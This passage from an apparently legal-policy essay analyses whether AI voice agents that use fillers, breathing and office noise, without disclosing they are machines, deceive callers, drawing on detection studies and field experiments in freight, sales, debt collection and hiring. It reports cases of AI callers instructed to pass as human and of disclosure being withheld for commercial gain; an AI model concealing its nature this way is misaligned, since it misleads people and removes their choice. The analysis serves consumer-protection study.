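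The filler is harder to classify. It suggests hesitation, so if the software doesn't hesitate, the filler would be superficial state deception. Danaher argues that this usually isn't deception, and that a cue isn't false merely because it comes from a robot. On his view, nobody can observe another mind directly, so behavior is the best evidence anyone has of feelings or intentions. If a robot behaves with complete and consistent affection, people are therefore justified in treating the affection as genuine.

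Danaher's argument is about mental states, however, and the problem in Ben's call is whether the caller is human, which the clinic knows and could tell him. Consistency doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent that imitated a receptionist perfectly would be more misleading than a clumsy one. Danaher's view is more useful when Ben already knows that he is talking to software. Then the remaining question is whether a machine's "um" is a fake hesitation, and it is reasonable to say that it isn't.

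### Useful sounds, wary listeners and actors

Designers often object that the cues are meant to help users. Xiao and Ng (2025) argue that humanlike features let people talk to a system in familiar terms and with less mental effort, and that critics should judge them by their function. Research on conversation partly supports this. Albert and colleagues point out that people rely on hesitations to recognize what a speaker is doing, although software engineers tend to filter them out as noise.

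The usefulness of these cues is a good reason to build them, but a weak defense to a charge of deception. In *International Harvester*, the FTC wrote that deception never offers benefits that it must weigh against the harm. It weighs benefits when it judges unfairness. Usefulness still matters as evidence of what a sound means. If listeners mostly take an "um" as a sign to wait, it mostly conveys something true. That argument is decent for a filler during a lookup, poor for an "um" in a sentence the agent had ready, and almost worthless for office chatter.

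Another objection is that people now expect AI on the phone. What a sound conveys depends on its audience, and if everyone expected AI, an "um" might be like the click of a phone's camera, which imitates a mechanical shutter but fools nobody. Even Albert and colleagues suggest that people may soon stop assuming a caller is human. But a practice can be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority, and a clinic's patients will include many who have never knowingly spoken to a voice agent.

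Growing suspicion could also make the cues more misleading. While people assume that callers are human, a filler word only confirms what they already think. Once they start to wonder, they will listen for signs, and a breath or a ringing phone may persuade them that the caller is human. The clinic could then no longer say that Ben already held his mistaken belief before the call. Experiments are needed to show how well people can hear the difference between a human and an AI.

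Defenders of the cues can also point to humans who fake things. Call center workers read from scripts and sometimes use invented names, and actors in commercials play delighted customers. People don't usually call this illegal, so defenders can argue that a machine's scripted "um" is no worse.

The scripted worker is the easier case. Even if she sounds insincere, her voice truthfully conveys that a person is speaking. She can also abandon the script if Ben says that he has chest pains. Her invented name is false, but it misleads him about little that he is likely to care about. Actors in commercials are excused because the audience knows how commercials work, and that excuse fails when the audience doesn't know. Warren treated it as settled that a seller may not falsely claim a testimonial from a respected source. If the clinic hired an actor to phone Ben and pretend to be Dr. Shah, nobody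 would excuse the call as a performance.

### Does an opening disclosure cure the impression?

Suppose the clinic keeps the fillers and the office noise but has the agent begin, "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling from Westfield Clinic." Whether this solves the problem depends on when Ben hears the disclosure and what he hears afterward.

Timing matters because of the FTC's rule about first contact, which the encyclopedia salespeople broke. Under that rule, an admission at the end of Ben's call would come too late. Disclosure on request might also come too late, because by the time Ben asks, he has already given the caller his attention and perhaps his date of birth. If the cues have worked, he has no reason to ask. A disclosure in the agent's first sentence avoids these problems.

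The rest of the call can undo even an early disclosure, because the FTC judges the overall impression. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since people may read only the headline. Hartzog writes that the agency checks whether a written disclosure is prominent, easy to understand, placed where people will look, close to the claim it qualifies, and free from distractions. On the phone, a disclosure could fail because the agent rushes it, gives it before Ben has the phone to his ear, or plays office noise behind it.

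If Ben does hear and understand it, he knows that software is speaking. The fillers then lose most of their false meaning, and an "um" tells him to wait. Some ethicists would still call this deception. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, divide humanlike design into four levels, from machines that claim nothing human to those that claim feelings and a self. They call it "transparent" deception when a humanlike machine admits that it is a machine, though they recommend this level as the standard for most uses. An agent that says "I" and leaves people's assumptions uncorrected is at the next level, which they would allow only for a strong reason.

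Babel and colleagues use "deception" more broadly than the law does. They ask whether a design encourages people to treat a machine as human, which can happen even when people know it is a machine. The test under Section 5 is whether a practice is likely to mislead. If Ben knows that the caller is an AI, and nothing later in the call is likely to make him think otherwise, the fillers don't deceive him in the legal sense.

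The office noise is harder to cure. Some automated services pass calls to human operators, so if the AI assistant pauses and Ben then hears typing and voices, he may reasonably think a person has taken over. Or he may hand the phone to his wife, who keeps their calendar and would hear the fake office without having heard the opening disclosure. The clinic could repeat the disclosure whenever either might happen, but turning off the noise would be simpler.

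## Can people tell that a caller is a machine?

A voice agent's "um" would mislead nobody if people always recognized the agent within a sentence or two. Researchers have mostly tested this by playing people recordings of human and AI voices and asking which is which. In some studies listeners could hardly tell the two apart, while in another they correctly identified about five in six of the AI voices. Few researchers have tested live conversations, and the most detailed live test used video calls, where people could also watch the speaker's mouth.

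### Tests with recordings

The lowest scores come from *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a study of voice phishing, in which scammers phone people to get money or personal details. Twenty-two Americans listened to 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the start of a scam call on a subject such as a frozen bank account or a lottery prize. Two men recorded half the clips, and a commercial speech synthesizer produced the other half from the same scripts. Listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "uncertain", and were right 37.5% of the time. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

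The researchers describe this as worse than chance, which they put at 50%. But they counted every "uncertain" as a mistake, and random guesses among three answers would be right only a third of the time. The result therefore shows that listeners had little idea, not that they were reliably wrong. They often didn't realize this, since almost half were "very confident" about at least five of their answers. The study is small, so the results for individual clips are weak evidence.

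In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges. They recorded volunteers talking for 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech-to-speech AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Players of an online game heard these recordings mixed with conversations between two people, and judged whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgments. They judged the AI to be human 7 to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They correctly identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

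Some features of the game made the machines harder to detect than they would be on a call. The researchers told many of the systems to play a human role, such as a taxi driver, and threw out recordings in which a system identified itself as a machine. They also evened out the pauses between speakers, so players couldn't notice slow replies.

The game also included 144 entirely synthetic conversations. Their scripts came from real conversations or from a language model, with interjections and filler words added. The researchers cloned the volunteers' voices, left gaps of about a fifth of a second between turns and added background noise. Players detected 63.8% of these conversations, compared with 83.6% of the AI systems that had talked to a volunteer.

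The largest study is by Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They surveyed 4,100 US adults, each of whom heard one recording or read one transcript, usually of a scam. The callers were either people or one of six AI voice models. Listeners identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI, but fewer than half recognized the human voices as human (24.3 to 45.8%, depending on the recording).

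### Hits, false alarms and d′

A listener who answered "AI" every time would catch every machine without being able to tell one voice from another. To separate ability from suspicion, psychologists compare two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of AI voices that listeners call AI.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human voices that listeners call AI.

They combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

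d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If listeners call human voices AI just as often as they call AI voices AI, d′ is 0, no matter how many AI voices they correctly identify. A listener who leans toward neither answer is right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

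In the study by Heiding and colleagues, H is 70.3%, so z(H) is 0.53. If listeners who didn't recognize a voice as human called it AI, then F for the human voices they recognized most often is 100 − 45.8 = 54.2%, z(F) is 0.11, and d′ is 0.53 − 0.11, or about 0.4. For the human voices they recognized least often, F is 75.7%, z(F) is 0.70, and d′ is about −0.2. These figures are rough because H is an average over all the AI voices, and d′ would be higher if some listeners were unsure instead of calling the human voices AI. But the 70% hit rate mostly reflects suspicion, since listeners were about as suspicious of human voices.

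The same calculation gives a much better result for the players in the online game:

| Study and voices | AI voices called AI | Human voices recognized | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, least recognized humans | 70.3% | 24.3% | −0.2 |
| Heiding and colleagues, most recognized humans | 70.3% | 45.8% | 0.4 |
| Li and colleagues, synthetic conversations with fillers and noise | 63.8% | 70.3% | 0.9 |
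| Li and colleagues, AI systems talking to a volunteer | 83.6% | 70.3% | 1.5 |

In the small vishing study, d′ was about 0.

Abertay University researchers ran two experiments with 300 Scottish participants and told some of them that AI can convincingly reproduce Scottish accents, according to the university's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. Those participants became less inclined to assume that a voice was human, but no better at telling human voices from AI ones. Warnings about the danger of AI scams had little effect unless they included the information about accents.

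Suspicion also depends on what people hear. Heiding and colleagues found that listeners rated the same AI models as less humanlike and less trustworthy when the script was a scam. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a test with 47 listeners, people judged real speech most accurately and synthetic speech least accurately, the opposite of the pattern for the scam recordings. A patient called by a clinic about an appointment has less reason for suspicion than someone asked for a card number, so the 70% hit rate is probably too high for ordinary business calls.

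### The signs people listen for

After each clip in the vishing study, listeners explained their answers. The researchers sorted these explanations into 315 reasons, of which 112 concerned interruptions in speech:

- filler words (28)
- hesitations (22)
- pauses (19)
- stuttering (17)
- breathing (14)
- faltering speech (12)

Listeners mostly treated faltering speech as a sign that the speaker was human. One wrote, "He faltered in the speech at least once." Listeners distrusted smooth or monotonous voices, so they mistook some real people for machines.

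This way of judging failed because the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Only a few listeners seem to have considered that such sounds might be deliberate. One remarked that breathing and background noises could be added "to trick people".

A regulator could use these answers to help show what an "um" conveys, because ordinary listeners said, without being asked about fillers, that hesitation meant a person was speaking. But the study doesn't show that fillers made the AI clips more convincing, because every clip had them. Showing that would require playing the same AI voice with and without its "um".

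To find out what gave the machines away, Li and colleagues had raters score the conversations on 18 features. The AI systems came close to people in pronunciation, memory and logic. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely used fillers or breathed audibly. They also agreed, thanked and apologized too much. Some of the settings that vendors sell would fix some of these faults, but adding fillers would do little to hide excessive agreement, such as calling every travel plan a fantastic choice.

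The synthetic conversations come closest to testing such a fix. With fillers, short gaps and background noise, d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.9. This suggests that the cues make a machine harder to detect, but both speakers were synthetic. The conversations also differed in their wording and in how the researchers made the voices, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop came from the fillers or the noise.

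A familiar accent may also persuade listeners that a voice is human. The Scottish technology site DIGIT reports that listeners couldn't tell original recordings from AI-transformed ones and tended to assume that both were human, especially when the voice had a Dundee accent. Kirk, the Abertay researcher who described the results, said listeners reasoned "that has to be a real voice" because it sounded so local. A deployer may choose a regional voice only so that callers can understand it easily, but the choice could also make them less likely to suspect a machine.

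AI voices don't always need hesitations to pass as human. Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes an industry test in which 1,326 radio listeners heard either a professional voice actor or an AI reading the same station announcements. They couldn't reliably tell which they had heard, and the two versions scored almost the same for trust, energy and likability. But people expect an announcer to sound polished, whereas they expect a receptionist to look things up and lose her place, so a perfectly fluent receptionist is more likely to seem odd.

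### Why the results differ

The length of the recording is one reason. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that listening tests almost always use short sentences played on their own. A few seconds of speech may contain no mistakes, but in a minute of conversation an AI has time to misplace a stress or agree too eagerly. Even with longer formats, much depends on the voice. In a test at Oslo Metropolitan University, 60 students heard clips from podcasts made by people or by AI. Digi.no's *KI-stemmer lurte mange podkast-lyttarar* (2026) reports that most could tell human from AI voices, but more than half misjudged one AI podcast. The podcasts were in English, and none of the students was a native speaker.

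Hearing examples beforehand seems to matter less. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners heard two real and two AI voices before the test but still recognized AI clones as AI only about 60% of the time. In a separate task, other listeners thought a clone and the person it copied were the same speaker about 80% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples first helped only slightly.

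Researchers disagree about whether experience with AI helps people recognize it. In the online game, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, and Li and colleagues expect people to get better as they hear more AI speech. But Heiding and colleagues found no such advantage. In their study, people who never used AI identified 54.4% of AI callers, and those who used it often identified 51.2%. The game gave players points for correct answers and let them return for more rounds, so it may have attracted people who were good at it or given them practice that ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide.

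A phone line could make detection harder. Li and colleagues recorded their conversations in a professional studio, whereas an ordinary phone call loses the highest and lowest frequencies, and with them some of the faint flaws in a synthetic voice. But phone calls keep the delays that the researchers removed from their recordings. A wait of two or three seconds before each answer, as in the negotiation test of Spanish-speaking agents, is a strong hint that something is unusual, though a weaker one if the agent fills the wait with "um, let me see".

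In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 paid participants each spent about ten minutes on a video call with an AI agent. Nobody had told them it was an AI, and the agent had instructions to pass as human. Afterward, 80.5% said they had realized within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, another 13% said it had taken them less than 30 seconds, and 1% said they had never realized.

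This is the best evidence that people can tell, and a deployer would cite it. But it is weaker evidence about phone calls, because participants most often said they recognized the agent by its unnatural movement, and many mentioned facial expressions or badly matched lips, none of which can be seen on a phone call. They rated the sound as the most realistic part of the agent. The agents also took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, which is slow even for a voice agent.

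The researchers may also have inflated the result by telling participants that they had been talking to an AI before asking how long it had taken them to realize. People who had merely found the call strange could easily remember this as having known, and people are often reluctant to admit being fooled. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that the mouth had given the agent away "from the very beginning".

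These results may already be out of date. Tavus, one of the two companies that supplied the agents' faces, released a live video model called Griffin in October 2026. *Tavus and face-to-face AI* (Neely, 2026) reports the company's claim that 48% of the people who spoke to Griffin thought it was human. Neely had not seen how Tavus ran the test, so the 48% isn't directly comparable with the 1% in the earlier study. The systems in the online game are older still. GPT-Live, which came later, often begins an answer with "mm", one of the habits that Li and colleagues found missing.

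### Would a reasonable person be misled on a real call?

The players in the game knew that many of the speakers were machines, and their only task was to find them. Ben, the patient whose clinic calls to move his appointment, is thinking about whether he is free on Friday. He is unlikely to listen for signs that the caller is a machine, even if he has wondered about other callers before. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, 301 of 503 UK adults remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a person.

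The players called almost 30% of real people machines. Suppose that people answering the phone are just as sensitive, with a d′ of 1.51, but mistake only 5% of real callers for machines. By the formula for d′, z(F) is then −1.64, z(H) is −1.64 + 1.51 = −0.13, and H is about 45%. They would miss more than half of the machines, while the players missed one in six. For the synthetic conversations with fillers and noise, the hit rate would fall from 64% to about 22%.

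The 5% is only an illustration, and a real call differs in other ways. Ben can hear delays that the players couldn't, and he can ask an unexpected question. But he isn't concentrating on the voice, so his sensitivity may be lower than theirs. Even the Brisbane radio host, who works with voices for a living, took several minutes to realize that "Daniel" was a machine. On balance, people probably detect an AI less often on an ordinary call than in tests where they have been warned.

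A regulator only needs to show that such calls are likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable people. Players trying to identify machines missed more than a third of the synthetic conversations that had fillers and background noise. It would be hard to call all of them unreasonable, since most listeners in other studies also found the task difficult.

A deception case is stronger when the deployer calls people who are worse at detecting AI. The 2026 survey of AI-generated voices describes a large game-based study in which older people and non-native speakers did worse than others. If a company aims its calls at retirees, the FTC would consider how an ordinary retiree would react, so the average score of younger online volunteers would be a poor defense.

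Almost 30% of the listeners who heard an AI in the 4,100-person study didn't identify it, even though listeners doubted most of the human callers. A deployer could cite that doubt as evidence that people have become too suspicious for any cue to mislead them, but the listeners were mostly hearing scams.

The deployer's stronger argument is that its cues may not have caused the mistake. These studies show that people often fail to recognize AI voices, but they don't isolate the effect of a filler word or an office hum. If an agent with no added cues would fool just as many people, the deployer can say that its "um" changed nothing and that the only remaining complaint is its failure to disclose that the caller was an AI. The regulator could still rely on the impression left by the whole call, but it would have a much stronger case with experimental evidence that the cues mislead people. To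 test this, researchers would need to place real phone calls with the same agent and script, switch the cues on for half the calls, and ask people afterward to describe who had called, without first mentioning AI.

An experiment that varied fillers and background noise in AI phone calls would be practical, because researchers have already run a similar one. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics by phone with about 4,300 US adults. The researchers varied whether the caller sounded male or female and found that this made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the caller was.

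Detection is also a poor guide to whether people do what a caller asks. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the scammer's request, and about 36% said so when the caller was a cloned voice posing as a sister in trouble. The best predictor of their answer was how persuasive they found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was human. Participants were only saying what they would do, with no money at stake, but a deployer could still use this result to argue that a false belief about who is calling doesn't affect people's choices and so isn't material.

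## What does an undisclosed AI call cost the person who answers?

A patient who mistakes a voice agent for a receptionist may still get the appointment he wants. Whether the mistake harmed him is a separate question. In law, it takes two forms, whether the deception was material and whether it caused an injury. The best evidence comes from field experiments in which companies randomly varied who or what phoned their customers and recorded what the customers did. Most took place in China, and some used scripted software much cruder than today's voice agents. The experiments also focused more on outcomes that mattered to the companies, such as sales and repayments, than on how the customers fared.

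### Truck drivers and filler words

The experiment closest to the question is by Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that finds loads for truck drivers. Its AI caller phoned 11,000 drivers to ask whether they still drove a certain route, whether they could take a load and whether their truck was empty. The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to six versions of the call:

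- a plain script
- the plain script with a disclosure in the greeting ("I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics")
- interjections, such as "well", "mm-hmm" and "super!"
- fillers, such as "that, uh…" and "so, um…"
- both interjections and fillers
- interjections, fillers and the disclosure

According to the study's abstract, disclosure reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. The humanlike cues raised response by over 5.6%, conversation length by over 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept the load by over 10.1%. The estimates in Xu and colleagues' online appendix show that the 11, 5.6 and 10.1 are percentage points, while the figure for length can only be a relative change. The 5.6 and 10.1 also come from the version with interjections alone, which had the weakest effect of the three undisclosed humanlike versions. Fillers alone raised the share of drivers willing to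 take the load much more, from about 35% to about 55%.

The top row of the table below gives approximate shares for the plain script, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. "Unclear" marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Version of the call | Responded | Willing to take the load | Gave information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain script | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Disclosure | −11 | +1 (unclear) | −3 (unclear) |
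| Interjections | +6 | +10 | +2 (unclear) |
| Fillers | +7 | +20 | +11 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7 | +13 | +9 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +2 (unclear) | +15 | +8 |

"Responded" must mean more than picking up the phone, because drivers hear the disclosure only after they answer. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, reports that drivers were more likely to hang up when the caller disclosed that it was a machine.

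Disclosure did not clearly change how many drivers were willing to take the load. Fewer drivers stayed on the line, but about 49% of those who did were willing, compared with 42% on calls without disclosure. Most of the drivers who hung up would probably have refused anyway. If so, disclosure saved them some time and lost the platform very few willing drivers, although the results don't rule out a drop of two percentage points in the share of all drivers who were willing.

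The humanlike cues worked at least as well when the caller had disclosed that it was an AI. Adding interjections and fillers raised response by 13 points and willingness by 14 in the disclosed call, compared with 7 and 13 in the undisclosed call. If the cues worked only by convincing drivers that a person was speaking, disclosure in the greeting should have removed most of their effect.

However, the disclosure was poor. In every version the caller's next line was "I am the dispatcher", so some drivers may have thought an AI had transferred them to a human. The greetings also differed in more than the word "AI". Drivers on the disclosed call learned at once that a company's customer service was calling, while drivers on the plain call heard only "Hello, master" (a polite way to address a driver in Chinese) and had to reply before learning who was calling. Some of the 11-point drop may therefore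 be a reaction to customer service calls in general.

Willingness to take a load was also a weak commitment, because the caller told drivers that someone else would discuss the price later. The cues mostly led drivers who would otherwise have refused to show tentative interest. The researchers graded intention as high, medium or low, and few drivers showed high intention in any version. Only fillers without interjections clearly increased that number.

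The effect on what drivers reveal is more troubling for them. With fillers, the share of drivers who gave information rose from about half to about 60%. In one sample call, the AI asks a driver where his truck is, whether it is empty, where his load is going and when he expects to arrive. Xu and colleagues suggest that drivers said more because the cues made them trust the caller. But calls with fillers also lasted longer, which gave drivers more time to talk.

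None of the six versions included background noise, and no published field experiment appears to have tested office noise by itself. Vendors who say office noise builds trust may be right, but they have no public evidence from real calls.

### Sales calls

Disclosure made a much bigger difference when the AI was selling something. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received a sales call from either an AI or a human worker. The calls offered loan renewals to customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS. The undisclosed AI sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones, but telling customers before the conversation that the caller was an AI reduced purchase rates by 79.7%.

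That figure is relative, so if the undisclosed AI would have made ten sales, the disclosed one would have made two. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for hang-ups. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software was the same.

Temple University's Fox School, where Luo works, headlined its account of the study *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*. A deployer who read this would have a clear commercial reason not to disclose. The study also describes late disclosure as a way to reduce the loss of sales. But by then the customer has listened to the whole pitch under a false impression, which the FTC's rule about first contact is meant to prevent.

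Disclosure eliminated most of the loan sales but not the truckers' willingness to take a load, because loan customers depend more on the caller's explanation, so a low opinion of the caller matters more to them. A driver knows his own route and will haggle over the price with a person later. The drivers were also being offered paid work rather than a debt.

The sales study is also old. In 2019 few people had spoken to an AI by phone, and the customers with more experience of AI reacted less to the disclosure. The drop may be smaller now, but there is little newer evidence on sales. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear a sentence explaining why an AI was doing the job, for instance because it could offer earlier appointments. The registry entry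 gives no results.

### Debt collection

Two studies of AI debt collectors seem to contradict each other. The first, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* by Fang, Chang and colleagues, reports two randomized experiments with a loan collection business. The AI callers didn't disclose that they were AI, and they displayed whatever emotion their instructions called for. They collected 49 to 94% more than human workers did when the emotion suited the borrower, which meant being pleasant to people who were slightly late and negative toward people who were repeatedly late. When the emotion didn't suit the borrower, the AI did worse than the humans because it kept following the bad instruction.

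Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI debt collectors collected less than humans. A Chinese online lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to human callers and others to an AI for the first four days of calls. On the first day the AI collected a third less than the humans, and by the fourth day it was still about a quarter behind. Humans then took over the AI's calls and recovered most of the difference, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less.

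The most important difference between the studies is probably the voice. Choi and colleagues describe their AI's voice as "easily recognized as not human", so their borrowers generally knew that an AI was calling. The borrowers in the other study were not told, and may often have thought they were talking to a person.

The scripts differed too. The lender's AI used the same lines however late the payment was, and sorted everything the borrower said into seven categories. The lender's AI may have been closer to the AI with the wrong emotional instructions, which also performed worse than humans. The lender upgraded the software five times, mainly to help it understand speech better, but the gap between the AI and humans stayed wide.

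Human effort explains only a small part of the gap. The lender's human collectors called each borrower 29% more often on the first day and left less time between calls. Choi and colleagues attribute less than two points of the nine-point gap on that day to the shorter intervals. Humans also phoned more of the borrowers' relatives and colleagues at first, but the AI still collected less after the lender stopped such calls in the first few days.

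The 49 to 94% is the difference between an AI that followed its instructions closely and human workers who followed them less well. Some of that difference may come from borrowers' belief that the AI was human, but how much is unknown because neither study used the same AI with and without disclosure.

Choi and colleagues offer a reason why that belief might matter. Both human and AI callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise, and those who did promise were less likely to follow through. Borrowers who promised were more likely to pay that day than those who didn't, by 25 points if they had spoken to a human but only 13 if they had spoken to the AI. People who make promises may differ from people who don't, but the figures fit the idea that a promise to a machine feels less binding.

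Suppose Ana, who has fallen behind on her car loan, gets a call from "Emily," an AI voice agent that doesn't disclose it is an AI. Emily hesitates, sighs and says she understands, and Ana promises to pay by Friday. If Ana would have felt free to break a promise to software, the collection agency has used a false impression to put her under moral pressure. No experiment has tested this directly. An experiment could have a human-sounding AI collector call people with and without a disclosure, and record which promises they kept.

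### People who prefer the machine

Disclosure doesn't always deter people, because some would rather talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, named Anna AI, said at the start that it was an AI, and applicants knew that a human would make the hiring decision. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

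Applicants who spoke to the AI received offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those who spoke to a human, and they rated the quality of the interview about the same. They found the conversation less natural but reported gender discrimination about half as often. But 5% of the applicants ended their interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants may have preferred the AI because it seemed fairer, treated everyone alike, and was always available.

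This is good evidence that disclosure need not ruin a call, but it doesn't show that people in general are indifferent. In the experiment, 22% chose the human. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, points out that the experiment covered only one provider, one labor market and one kind of job. Job applicants also have a strong reason to stay on the line, whereas someone who receives a sales call can hang up without losing anything.

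Embarrassment may be another reason to prefer a machine. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports research in which the predicted probability of feeling stigmatized was 19% after contact from a human collector and 11% after contact from an AI. People trusted the two about equally. If Ana is ashamed of her missed payments, she might find it easier to explain them to software. She loses that relief if the agency makes its AI pass as Emily.

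### The company's gain and the person's loss

The experiments are much better at measuring what the company gained than what the person lost:

| Possible loss | What the experiments measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Purchases and repayments | Whether people were worse off for buying or paying |
| Time | Longer calls with fillers; more hang-ups after disclosure | Whether people who stayed regretted the time |
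| Information | More drivers giving information when they heard fillers | Whether anyone used it against them |
| Choice | How many people picked an AI or a human when they knew | How many people on undisclosed calls would have chosen differently |
| Trust | Later missed payments after calls from a recognizable AI | How people react when they discover that an AI passed as human |

A company's gain looks most like a customer's loss when money is involved. A customer who renews a loan may have needed it, or may now be paying interest she can't afford. Luo and colleagues counted purchases and didn't follow the buyers afterward. A borrower who repays a collector has less cash but also less debt. He may be better off, since late fees stop growing, unless he needed the money for rent. The lender's AI sometimes suggested that borrowers short of money borrow from family or friends, so repaying one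 debt could create another.

People lose some time to undisclosed AI calls, but usually not much. Suppose 11% of people would hang up at once if an AI disclosed itself, and without disclosure they stay for 50 seconds, about the length of most of the truckers' sample calls. In a million undisclosed calls, those 110,000 people would lose about 1,500 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $30,000, or 28 cents per person. A long sales call, such as the one the Brisbane radio host took from "Daniel", would take more of a person's time.

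Daniel also didn't tell her at first that the call was being recorded, according to the ADM+S Centre. The truckers may have spoken more freely because they took the caller for human, but they gave more information even when the AI had disclosed itself. A dispatcher also needs those answers to find them work. The same openness would be more harmful if a caller used it to work out how much someone could afford to pay.

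The loss of choice is harder to quantify, but it occurs even if nothing goes wrong later. Anyone who would have asked for a human or hung up has lost the chance to do so. The size of this group varies a lot with the setting. In the interviews, 22% preferred a human when they could have one, but only 5% refused to continue with the AI. People may therefore prefer a human without being willing to give up much to get one.

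Some evidence on long-term trust exists, but it concerns a different kind of call from the one discussed here. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. By contrast, when a borrower's first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human, the lender collected less at first but caught up within days. The researchers suggest that contact from an AI may alienate people in a way that later human calls can't repair, though they accept that an equally ineffective human might do the same damage.

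Those borrowers could hear that the caller was a machine, so their reaction doesn't show how people respond when they discover they have been fooled. No published field experiment appears to have let people believe that an AI caller was human, told them the truth afterward and then tracked whether they trusted the business. Anger at the deception could make the damage worse, but people might care less if the call was pleasant and useful. A company that kept records of complaints and later purchases could find out which happens.

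Undisclosed AI calls may also harm people who never receive one. Choi and colleagues suggest that once AI callers are hard to recognize, people may assume every caller is an AI and become less cooperative with all of them. Other companies' concealment would then hurt human collectors and clinic receptionists, as well as patients who stopped answering their clinic's calls.

### Does a change in behavior make the deception material?

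The right way to test materiality is to compare the same call with and without disclosure that the caller is an AI. The sales study did this, and its result is strong evidence of materiality. If four in five sales disappear when customers know they are talking to an AI, the caller's nature is material to those sales.

The truckers' experiment includes a comparison even closer to the practice in question, between one group that heard the humanlike cues without a disclosure and another that heard the same cues with one. Disclosure reduced response by 5.5 points but didn't clearly change willingness to take the load. A regulator would point out that ending a call is conduct. The company would reply that nearly everyone behaved the same way, and that the few who hung up probably had no interest in the load. Both readings are fair, and a court could reasonably find the evidence of materiality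 weak for this kind of call.

The cues' effect on behavior doesn't prove that they are material, because a cue can change behavior without misleading anyone. Fillers raised the share of drivers willing to take a load by 20 percentage points. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 calls from AI callers, in which gentle and stern tones persuaded more people than a flirtatious one, and plain statements worked better than questions. Neither a gentle tone nor a plain statement is a false claim, yet both affected what people did. The fillers may have worked on drivers in the same way, since they kept working after disclosure.

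To prove that an undisclosed AI caller's cues were deceptive and material, a regulator needs to show that the cues helped convey that a person was speaking, and that people would have acted differently if they had known the caller was an AI. The results for fillers help explain why a company would want the cues, but they don't establish either point.

Most applicants in the job interviews were happy with the AI, but that doesn't make the interviewer's nature immaterial, because materiality doesn't depend on which interviewer people prefer. If 78% choose an AI and 22% choose a human, the nature of the interviewer affects the choice of both groups. The deployer's better argument is that only 5% refused to go on, so knowing the truth made little difference in practice.

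The answer therefore depends on the purpose of the call. The evidence is strong for sales calls. For debt collection it is suggestive, because people seem to treat promises to machines differently, but nobody has isolated the effect of disclosure. The evidence is weakest for calls like the one Ben received from his clinic. He would probably have moved his appointment to Friday even if he had known the caller was a machine, and the clinic could cite the truckers in its defense.

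If a deployer turned on office noise to make callers think they had reached a staffed desk, the FTC may not need experiments to prove materiality, because the deployer would have to rebut a presumption of it. The deployer would then need experimental evidence more than the FTC would. It should test its own calls, because results from Chinese truck drivers or Filipino job applicants may not persuade an American court.

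### Does it prove an injury?

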